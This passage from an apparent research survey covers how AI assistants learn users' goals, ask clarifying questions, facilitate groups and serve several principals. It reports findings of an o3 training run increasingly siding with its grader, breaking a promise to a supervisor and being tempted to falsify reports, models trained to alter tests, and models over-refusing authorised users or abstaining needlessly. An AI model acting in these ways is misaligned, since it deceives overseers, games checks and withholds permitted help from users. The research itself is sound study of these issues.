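In SOTOPIA, the collection of role-plays used in several experiments above, the other character also has a private goal. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains a model with a reward for each utterance instead of one score for the whole conversation. The reward also counts whether an utterance maintains the relationship or seeks information, as ways to help achieve the goal. The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for goal completion across SOTOPIA and 7.17 on the hardest scenarios.

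Jiang and colleagues had their self-play model and a model trained by this method each talk with the same untrained model. The self-play model did better, but the judge was again the one that had rewarded it in training.

These partners are still simulated. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also rewards single utterances for advancing a goal, and it used GPT-4o to play the other character in all the main experiments. Another test paired different models in 100 scenarios, which partly guards against habits that work on only one partner.

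In games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, players pursue goals within a group. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) gives separate rewards for reading other players, such as working out who is a werewolf, and for influencing what they believe or how they vote. A player can be good at one and bad at the other. Prabhumoye and colleagues' single reward was the same whether the system changed its partner's mind or the partner was about to act anyway.

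Other game developers need characters that do what the player asks. In the 2025 Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge, systems played game characters that had to stay in character and carry out requests within seven seconds (*Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue*, 2025). All the characters in the training data ran weapon shops (*Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents*, 2025). On each turn of the tasks that involved actions, the system chose a game function, such as selling an item, then used the result to write the merchant's reply. Unlike the guard in LIGHT, who only had to get the archer to pick up a sword, the merchant has to infer from the conversation which sword the player wants to buy.

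## How can a system find out what its user wants and act on it?

Like the merchant in the weapon shop, any assistant whose assigned goal is to help its user must first find out what that user wants. But *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes start with an imprecise idea of what they need and refine it by correcting what they get. For example, a traveller may realise that she minds changing planes only when an assistant offers her a flight with two connections.

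### When a question is worth its cost

Theorists call this kind of problem an assistance game. A person and a system share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Write $\theta$ for what the person wants and $P(\theta \mid h)$ for the system's belief about it after the conversation $h$. If the system has to act at once, its best action is the one that achieves

$$\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\,R(a,\theta).$$

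The person's words are evidence about $\theta$, and the system can ask for more before it acts. It should ask whenever the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking.

At the travel agency, 70% of callers want the cheapest flight and 30% the earliest. Suppose a caller who wanted the cheapest flight overpays by $20 if given the earliest, while a caller who wanted the earliest loses $200 by arriving late if given the cheapest. Always offering the cheapest flight then costs callers $0.3 \times 200 = \$60$ on average, and always offering the earliest costs $0.7 \times 20 = \$14$. A system that has to guess should therefore offer the earliest flight, even though most callers want the cheapest.

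A question that always gets a correct answer would remove this loss, so it is worth asking if it costs the caller less than $14 in time and patience. More generally, if $p$ is the probability that she wants the earliest flight, the question is worth asking when its cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < \min\big(200p,\; 20(1-p)\big).$$

If she mentions a tight budget and $p$ falls to 5%, the best guess becomes the cheapest flight, but the question is still worth up to $10. A question that costs $1 is worth asking unless $p$ is below 0.5% or above 95%.

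Questions are worth less if callers haven't made up their minds. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. After asking, the system still books the wrong flight for 3% of all callers at a cost of $200 each and for 7% at a cost of $20 each, an average loss of $7.40 per caller. The question is then worth $6.60 instead of $14. If four answers in ten were wrong, the system should offer the earliest flight whatever the caller replied, so asking would be pointless. Showing an undecided caller two flights with their prices might reveal more about what she wants.

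### Why reward for a single reply favours guessing

Suppose a program gives each of the system's replies 1 point if it books the right flight and 0 otherwise. Booking the cheapest flight as a guess earns 0.7 points on average. Asking "Do you care more about price or time?" earns 0 because it books no flight. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore trains the system not to ask. If the program scored the whole conversation instead, asking first would earn close to 1 point.

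In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply first asks about the user's preferences. A model that rates replies for helpfulness scores the first reply higher because it looks more complete. A test of the code gives both replies zero, since the first contains the wrong program and the second contains none. The question scores much higher only when the reward includes the next two or three turns, in which the user answers and the model writes the right program.

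Recordings of experts can teach a system what to ask, as the pharmacists' conversations did, but many tasks have no such recordings.

### Lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight and supplies the numbers in later messages.

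GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, so it could respond to questions. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers did not tell the tested models that more information was coming. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, and the table shows results for two of the strongest.

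| Task | GPT-4.1, all at once | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all at once | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97% | 73% | 97% | 68% |
| Query a database | 93% | 46% | 97% | 44% |
| Call software tools | 95% | 63% | 98% | 36% |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 92% | 71% | 90% | 64% |

Across all models and six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

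The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, using the 90th percentile of the scores to measure a model's good runs and the 10th percentile to measure its bad ones. Good runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the root cause is a failure to align with what the user means, not a lack of capability.

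Models often answered before they had enough information. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 31 on average when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it first tried in the last fifth. This comparison can't prove that early answers cause failure, because the conversations may differ in other ways.

Better evidence comes from another test, in which the researchers added a final message repeating everything the user had said. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59% to 77%. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received the same information without the earlier conversation, so the earlier turns hurt its performance even when the user's information was repeated. This resembles self-delusion, in which a system treats its own guesses as evidence about the user.

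The problem doesn't affect every long conversation. In a translation task where the user supplied two more sentences at each turn, neither of the two models tested did substantially worse. Each sentence could be translated more or less separately, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole answer.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when Laban and colleagues split tasks into just two pieces, so the problem may also affect real users who reveal more than one fact per message. They think real conversations would go worse than their simulations, because real users may never supply everything the model needs. They tested only English tasks with answers that could be scored, so the results may not apply to work such as creative writing.

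### How newer models do

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models. Revealing the task in pieces lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 by 16.4 and the older GPT-4o by 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the two experiments' figures aren't directly comparable. But within the new test, Luna's drop was still about 70% as large as GPT-4o's.

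The researchers also replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13 on programming, for an average gain of only 2.7 points across all tasks. Earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as bad guesses, so deleting them all does not work well in general.

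Results on other tasks vary. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used a model to score answers to patients' real questions, reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, though follow-up questions may be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that performance also dropped on questions that require combining several facts, and letting the model look up documents did not remove the drop. But GPT-5's performance was nearly stable in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how well personal assistants use earlier evidence, including images, as the state of the conversation changes.

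### Rewarding a reply for where it leads

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed, scores a reply by how the conversation is likely to continue. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $m$ for the model's reply, $g$ for the user's goal and $f$ for a simulated continuation. The reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

$R^*$ is a score for the task's result plus a judging model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A simulated user who knows $g$ takes part in the continuation, and the assistant has to discover $g$ by talking to that user. To save computation, the continuation covers only the next few turns. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator used similar rollouts to choose its replies, whereas CollabLLM uses them to train the model.

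The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it with simulated users. They also tested the original model after instructing it to ask questions.

| Model | Documents: similarity to the target (BLEU) | Code: programs that passed | Mathematics: correct answers | Documents: judge's engagement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
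| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the better of the two untrained versions, but the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks. Engagement scores rose far more than the documents' similarity to their targets, and engagement was also part of the training reward. A system trained this way could learn to seem collaborative without finding out much about what the user wants.

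In a study, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three models. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one complained that it kept asking the same ones. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information that a user had already given.

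CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions more often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but the share of unambiguous questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Whether this is a good trade depends, as in the travel agency's calculation, on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with an extra question. An unnecessary question may be acceptable when a mistake could cost $200, but one about a trivial detail wastes the user's time.

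### Waiting until there is enough information

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded models for recognising that they couldn't yet answer. In 90% of training conversations, the simulated user eventually supplied every piece of the task, and the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, some pieces never arrived, and the model earned 1 point for writing "Abstain". Training began with complete problems, then moved on to problems split into two pieces, then three, and so on up to five. The model advanced to the next stage when its average reward reached 80% of what it had earned on complete problems.

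The main measure was a model's score when given the task in pieces, as a percentage of its score when given all the pieces in one message. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this rose from 63% to 75%. The model also recognised 73% of unsolvable cases, up from 34%.

Too much reward for abstaining backfired. The researchers varied the proportion of unsolvable conversations in the training of an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

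| Training | Score in pieces as a share of score in one message | Unsolvable cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 23% |
| No unsolvable conversations | 64% | 17% |
| 10% unsolvable | 72% | 68% |
| 50% unsolvable | 27% | 93% |

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it abstained even less often than before. When half the conversations were unsolvable, it learned to abstain from tasks it could have solved.

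Abstaining is simpler than asking a good question, but a user who sees only "Abstain" doesn't learn what is missing. The method therefore works best when the user was going to supply the missing details anyway. For example, a traveller who doesn't realise that her budget matters may never mention it.

### Using the model's own best answer as a guide

Abstaining doesn't help if a user gives a complete but mistaken instruction and corrects it later. The model has no reason to abstain after the first message, and must then abandon its answer when the correction comes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, had GPT-4o trace the causes of failures in such conversations and in those where the user revealed a task in pieces. GPT-4o attributed at least 70% of the failures to the model's earlier replies.

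The researchers' remedy uses what the model would have said if it had received the full, correct instruction in one message. They selected conversations in which the model did worse than it would have done with that instruction, and trained it to improve its final reply $y$. The reward was

$$R = R_v + \alpha \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_0(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_{<t})\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the original model $p_0$ gives to the reply when it sees only the full instruction $x_{\text{full}}$. Chen and colleagues call this the single-turn anchor. It favours reasoning that fits the complete task over reasoning that continues an earlier mistake. The weight $\alpha$ keeps the anchor small enough that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

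The training used only arithmetic problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on problems revealed in pieces rose from 64% to 86%, compared with 80% when the reward was just for correct answers. On problems that the user corrected, it rose from 67% to 82%, slightly less than the 84% without the anchor. The three other models did better with the anchor in both situations. Performance on programming problems also improved, although the training included none. In one experiment, the anchor achieved similar results without a reward for correct answers, which could make it useful for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

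Chen and colleagues compared their anchor training with abstention training on four kinds of task. When Qwen2.5-7B was given a task in pieces, it originally scored 55% of what it scored when given the whole task in one message. This rose to 74% with anchor training and 76% with abstention training. The anchor-trained model reached 77% when it was also told to abstain if necessary, so the two approaches may complement each other.

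In a separate comparison, CollabLLM's training did not improve performance on the two tasks. Its accuracy was 43% on arithmetic problems given in pieces, compared with 44% for the original Llama model and 65% with the anchor. This is probably because the simulated user provided all the facts without being asked, so asking good questions would have helped little. The anchor trains a model to use what the user has said, but not to find out what she has left out.

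### Does the system serve the user or the grader?

In an assistance game, the system and the user have the same reward by definition. In practice, the system's reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the system's output. The system may learn to pursue what the user wants or what the grader rewards, and its behaviour will look the same either way as long as the two match.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They changed what the model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. To do this, they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described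 a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The difference

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. Both parties need opposite preferences because a model that hears only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so it had no such behaviour to imitate.

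Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. On average across 14 coding tests, the model favored the grader more at later stages in all three kinds of conflict. Its preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

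They also tested a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
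|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late-stage model's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. Both tests put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership rather than with users, so the evidence that the model favors the grader over users comes from the tests of coding style.

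Training that rewards cheating can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. The average difference in favour of the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

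Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later stages absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and concluded that none explained it adequately. But they studied only one training run, and the documents could have changed the model in unintended ways. They also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

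The method was less accurate for users than for the other parties. The researchers checked it on models they had trained to please a particular party. It generally identified the right party, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model. Such an error could exaggerate how much a model favours the grader at any one stage, but it wouldn't readily explain why the tendency grew during training.

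The results also come from o3 before any safety training and mostly from short programming tasks, so they don't show how often a released assistant would put a grader's approval ahead of a customer's wishes when booking a flight.

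## How can one system serve several users at once?

Families and colleagues often use one assistant together, for example to plan a trip. The assistant has to find their request in a conversation that they are mostly having with each other. If they disagree about what they want, it also has to decide whose wishes to satisfy.

### Two users with one goal

*Multi-User MultiWOZ* is a corpus of 16,706 chats in which two tourists talk before each request. The researchers first observed pairs of people using Amazon's Alexa to look for gifts and news. The pairs asked each other questions, joked, weighed up options and mentioned friends by name. The researchers then asked online workers to write chats with these features. Each chat has two to four lines and keeps every detail of the original request, which can therefore serve as its summary.

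In one of them, the first user suggests taking a bus from a Cambridge college to a Pizza Hut. The second objects that the bus makes too many stops and proposes a taxi, and the first asks the system to book one. The original request was only for a taxi between the two places.

The researchers trained BART, a small language model, to turn each chat back into the original request. A booking system built for one user can then treat the rewritten request as if one person had typed it. If the rewriting happens on the users' device, their jokes and remarks about friends don't have to leave it.

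To test whether rewriting helps, the researchers compared three ways of identifying the users' aims, such as booking a train or finding a restaurant. A model trained on single-user requests scored 72 out of 100 when it received the whole chat as one long message, and 80 when it received the rewritten request. A model trained directly on the two-person chats scored 67. Rewriting also raised the score for recognising which facts the users wanted, such as a phone number, by 6.4 points, but it made little difference to recognising details they supplied, such as a day or a destination. On the conversations about gifts and news, which the rewriting model had not seen in training, rewriting raised the scores by 9 points for aims and 7 for supplied details.

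The rewriting model tended to make mistakes when the users discussed alternatives. In one chat, the first user asked for a train on Thursday, the second said they needed to go on Wednesday, and the first agreed. The model rewrote this as a request for a train on Thursday. Only about 2% of the chats contain this kind of deliberation, so the model had few examples to learn from. A larger model would probably do better. But if the two users had still disagreed about the day, no rewrite could have been correct, because a single request can't express two incompatible wishes.

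### Helping a group decide

When a group hasn't made up its mind, a system can act as a facilitator, which tries to improve the discussion and leaves the decision to the group. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this on a problem groups usually get wrong. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each person saw only some of them. With a point for every favourable fact and a point off for every unfavourable one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that each person's list favoured Myloria. The group had to pool what its members knew to discover that Eldoron was better.

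The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions. Some groups got no help, and others saw an opening message that encouraged everyone to share information. The rest had a facilitator, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. The facilitators knew none of the facts about the cities.

| Help | Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
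|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, for instance to say that the group hadn't heard from that person yet. The human facilitators, who were not professionals, did so in 25% of their messages. Some participants appreciated the prompting, while others felt singled out.

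The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided by adding up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the groups' choices than facts about the other cities, perhaps because everybody had started out preferring Myloria. GPT-4o thus made progress on its assigned goal of getting people to share what they knew, but it did not help the groups with their own goal of finding the best city.

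A facilitator can also influence a decision without anybody intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with real donations at stake. In the larger of its two studies (225 groups), a facilitator based on Gemini 2.5 Flash did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without it. But with one version of the facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without a facilitator. Judging by the transcripts, the facilitator's summaries may have given unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

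Participants still preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support this, since messages were no more evenly spread among members than before. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a facilitator has made a discussion fairer.

### When to speak

A system with one user replies to each message. In a group, people address most messages to each other, so the system also has to decide when to speak.

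Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, measured how well models decide when to contribute to a group chat. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about a research topic or the plans for a trip or event. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 messages containing facts that an assistant could usefully have contributed. For each message, they marked the best moment to send it and the range of moments they would have accepted. The models then read the conversations one message at a time and decided when to send each of the assistant's messages.

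In only 19% of cases, the 15 models, deciding live, picked a moment to speak that at least one participant had marked as best. People who had not taken part in the conversations did so in 24% of cases. The models spoke too early for every participant in 46% of cases and too late for every participant in 1%. Seeing the next five messages raised their score only to 22%, but reading the whole conversation first raised it to 58%, so they could often identify a good moment in hindsight.

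In 93% of the cases where a model explained why it was speaking, the only reason it gave was that the message was relevant at that point. Models almost never checked whether a later moment might be better. For example, a group planning a trip may mention hotels in passing and return to them twenty messages later, when prices would be much more useful. Assistants with one user similarly tend to answer before the user has supplied all the facts.

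The participants judged the moments in hindsight and often disagreed about which was best, though most messages had at least one moment that all of them found acceptable. A message sent during the conversation might also have changed what people said next. The scores therefore measure how well models predict people's preferences, not whether speaking at those moments would have helped the group.

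### A facilitator that learns restraint

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, developed a facilitator that chooses between "Speak" and "Silent" after every message from a participant. If it chooses to speak, it also writes the message. The underlying language model, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't change during learning. Instead, other models write a playbook of rules for it:

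1. A model reads recorded group conversations, along with the participants' ratings and the results of their tasks, and notes what helped and what didn't.
2. Another model uses these notes to add, change, merge or remove rules.
3. At selected points in other recordings, the facilitator responds once with the new playbook and once with the old one. A judging model says which response is better, without knowing which playbook produced it.
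4. The judge's explanations show which rules helped and which did harm, and the next round of editing takes this into account.

The recordings came from 144 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy question, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity. The facilitator in the recordings followed separate instructions that the researchers had written for each task. The learning process started from an empty playbook and had no access to those instructions.

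The final playbook has 53 rules. For example, the facilitator should stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, or when one participant has just asked another a question. Other rules call for it to ask one person a single question, or to point out which agreements are no longer possible after somebody leaves. At 736 points in conversations held back for testing, the judge preferred the playbook's choices to the original facilitator's 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

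Liu and colleagues then tested the playbook with 154 new groups, which held 462 conversations.

| Measure | Instructions for each task | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88% | 84% |
| Groups that agreed on a valid division of the money | 85% | 77% |

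The facilitator spoke about a quarter less, and participants reported less friction but only a tiny gain in comfort. Because the declines in the last two rows were not statistically significant, Liu and colleagues conclude that the playbook preserved task results. But with only about 150 groups per condition, the data can't rule out a real drop of 10 points or more in valid divisions of the money.

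The comparison was also not randomised. The two versions were tested with different people in separate studies, and those who got the playbook version had lower expectations of AI facilitators from the start. No group worked without a facilitator, so the comparison doesn't show whether either version was better than none. The judge may also have encouraged too much silence, because it assessed each decision separately and couldn't measure the overall effect of a facilitator that hardly ever speaks.

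The participants in the negotiation wanted different things, but they made the final decision themselves, so the facilitator did not have to choose between their goals. An assistant that books a flight or releases a document for several people has to make such choices.

### How one user role merges several people

Yang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the format in which language models receive conversations, which typically has one role each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. If a manager and an engineer share an assistant, the software has to put both people's messages under the user role, usually with their names attached. The model can read the names, but the format doesn't keep each person's wishes, permissions and private information separate. A name in the text is also easy to misuse, for example if the engineer claims that the head of personnel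 has approved his request.

Training adds to the problem. Fine-tuning on examples teaches the model one good reply to the whole conversation, and preference training usually gives each reply one score for how much raters like it on average. A reply that delights the manager but harms the engineer can therefore score the same as one that both find acceptable.

### A weighted sum, with rules

Yang and colleagues describe the task of an assistant with $N$ principals as choosing, from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted actions, the action $a$ that maximises

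$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a).$$

The action $a$ can be a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something. $U_i(a)$ measures how good $a$ is for person $i$, given that person's private information and level of authority, and $w_i$ is the weight of that person's interests. A policy with two kinds of rule determines which actions belong to $\mathcal{F}$, given the information people have shared. Under the authority rules, the assistant may not grant a request that would override a conflicting request from somebody with more authority. Under the access rules, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

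Suppose Ann and Ben have to fly to Seattle together and ask an assistant to book one flight for both. Ann cares most about arriving early, and Ben cares most about the price.

| Flight | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Weighted sum, 50% each | Weighted sum, Ann 75%, Ben 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and expensive | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Midday | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Late and cheap | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

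With equal weights, the assistant should book the midday flight, which is nobody's favourite. If Ann's weight rises to 75%, it should book the early flight, even though neither person's preferences have changed. If Ann's weight is $w$ and Ben's is $1-w$, the early, midday and late flights score $0.6w$, $0.4$ and $0.6(1-w)$. The early flight scores highest if $w$ is above two thirds, the late flight if $w$ is below one third, and the midday flight in between.

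The rules can override this calculation. If Ann is Ben's manager and insists on the early flight, an authority rule excludes the other two flights, however much Ben loses. If Ann has told the assistant privately that she wants to arrive early for a job interview at another company, an access rule stops it from telling Ben why.

### How well current models follow such rules

To find out whether models can follow explicit rules for several principals, Yang and colleagues tested 26 of them on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. It has three workplace tasks:

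- The assistant receives instructions from several people at once and has to decide which to accept. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new product while an engineer asks to continue it. The assistant then has to carry out the instructions it accepted, within limits that a program can check, such as a maximum number of words.
- The assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, for ten rounds of conversation. It has to answer authorised people and refuse everyone else, including people who put pressure on it or pretend to have permission.
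- The assistant arranges a meeting and has to find out when each person is free. In some versions, people state their availability at the start, and in others they reveal it only when asked.

The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the best models and for GPT-5.2, which did much worse at choosing instructions.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings | Average |
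|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average and arranged the most meetings, but it failed to arrange about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, partly because it was so cautious that it often failed to answer people who had a right to the information. An assistant that refused everybody would keep every secret, so a high privacy score means little without a high score for serving authorised people.

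Models followed instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2. Several models also protected private information less well as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a model that passes a single test may still leak information later.

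### Are several users really the cause?

To check whether the failures came from having several users, Yang and colleagues ran further tests on four older models. In the meeting task, they kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organiser, who knew everybody's calendar, speak for the group. Every model scored 15 to 32 points higher. When all the availability was stated at the start, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 94% of cases with one organiser and 63% with several people. This is good evidence that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty in this task.

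The presence of other users can make a model either better or worse at protecting secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 7 when the model was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 kept every secret when other people were present, but leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. All four models served authorised people better when nobody else was in the conversation.

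For conflicting instructions, the researchers kept only the requests from the people with the most authority and presented each one separately. This helped the two weaker models, made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7 points. Since the last two models did no better, confusion between people can't explain all the errors on these instructions.

Stating the rules more clearly did not reliably help either. Adding a list of everyone's identity and authority and a procedure for settling conflicts raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost nearly 7 points when junior employees had the highest authority, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles instead of the stated rules.

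Developers can also enforce some rules outside the language model. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects other people, describes such safeguards, including tying permissions to a verified identity, requiring extra approval for important actions and recording on whose authority the assistant acted. A database that checks permissions itself can withhold salaries from the engineer even if he convinces the assistant that he is the head of personnel. But such a check can't help the assistant choose which flight to book for Ann and Ben.

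The benchmark doesn't test that kind of decision, because its designers fixed the weights and rules in advance. The models never had to work out how much each person cared about an outcome or weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Other language models played the users in the access and meeting tasks. When the researchers used a weaker model to play them, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how often an assistant would succeed with real colleagues.

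### Who sets the weights?

In an assistance game, a system helps one person whose wishes it has to discover. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people with different wishes. The system maximises a combination $W(R_1,\dots,R_N)$ of their rewards, and its designers choose $W$. It can be the sum of everyone's rewards, or the smallest reward, which puts the worst-off person first.

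The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the early flight were worth 0.9 to Ann instead of 0.6. If the assistant maximised the sum, it would then choose the early flight, by 0.9 to 0.8. If it maximised the smallest reward, it would still choose midday, because the early flight gives Ben nothing. The assistant can't determine which rule is fair from Ann's and Ben's preferences, however much it learns about them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls such conflicts partly a normative matter of whose interests should take precedence.

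Designers must also decide how to put different people's rewards on one scale. In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues give everyone's rewards the same total, so nobody counts for more just by using bigger numbers. However, this treats a person who cares deeply about the flight the same as one who hardly cares.

Yang and colleagues stress that their benchmark's hierarchy is not a recommendation. In their view, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based for instance on who owns a task or has given consent. They also think users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. An assistant that simply followed seniority could give senior people even more power.

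### When it pays to exaggerate

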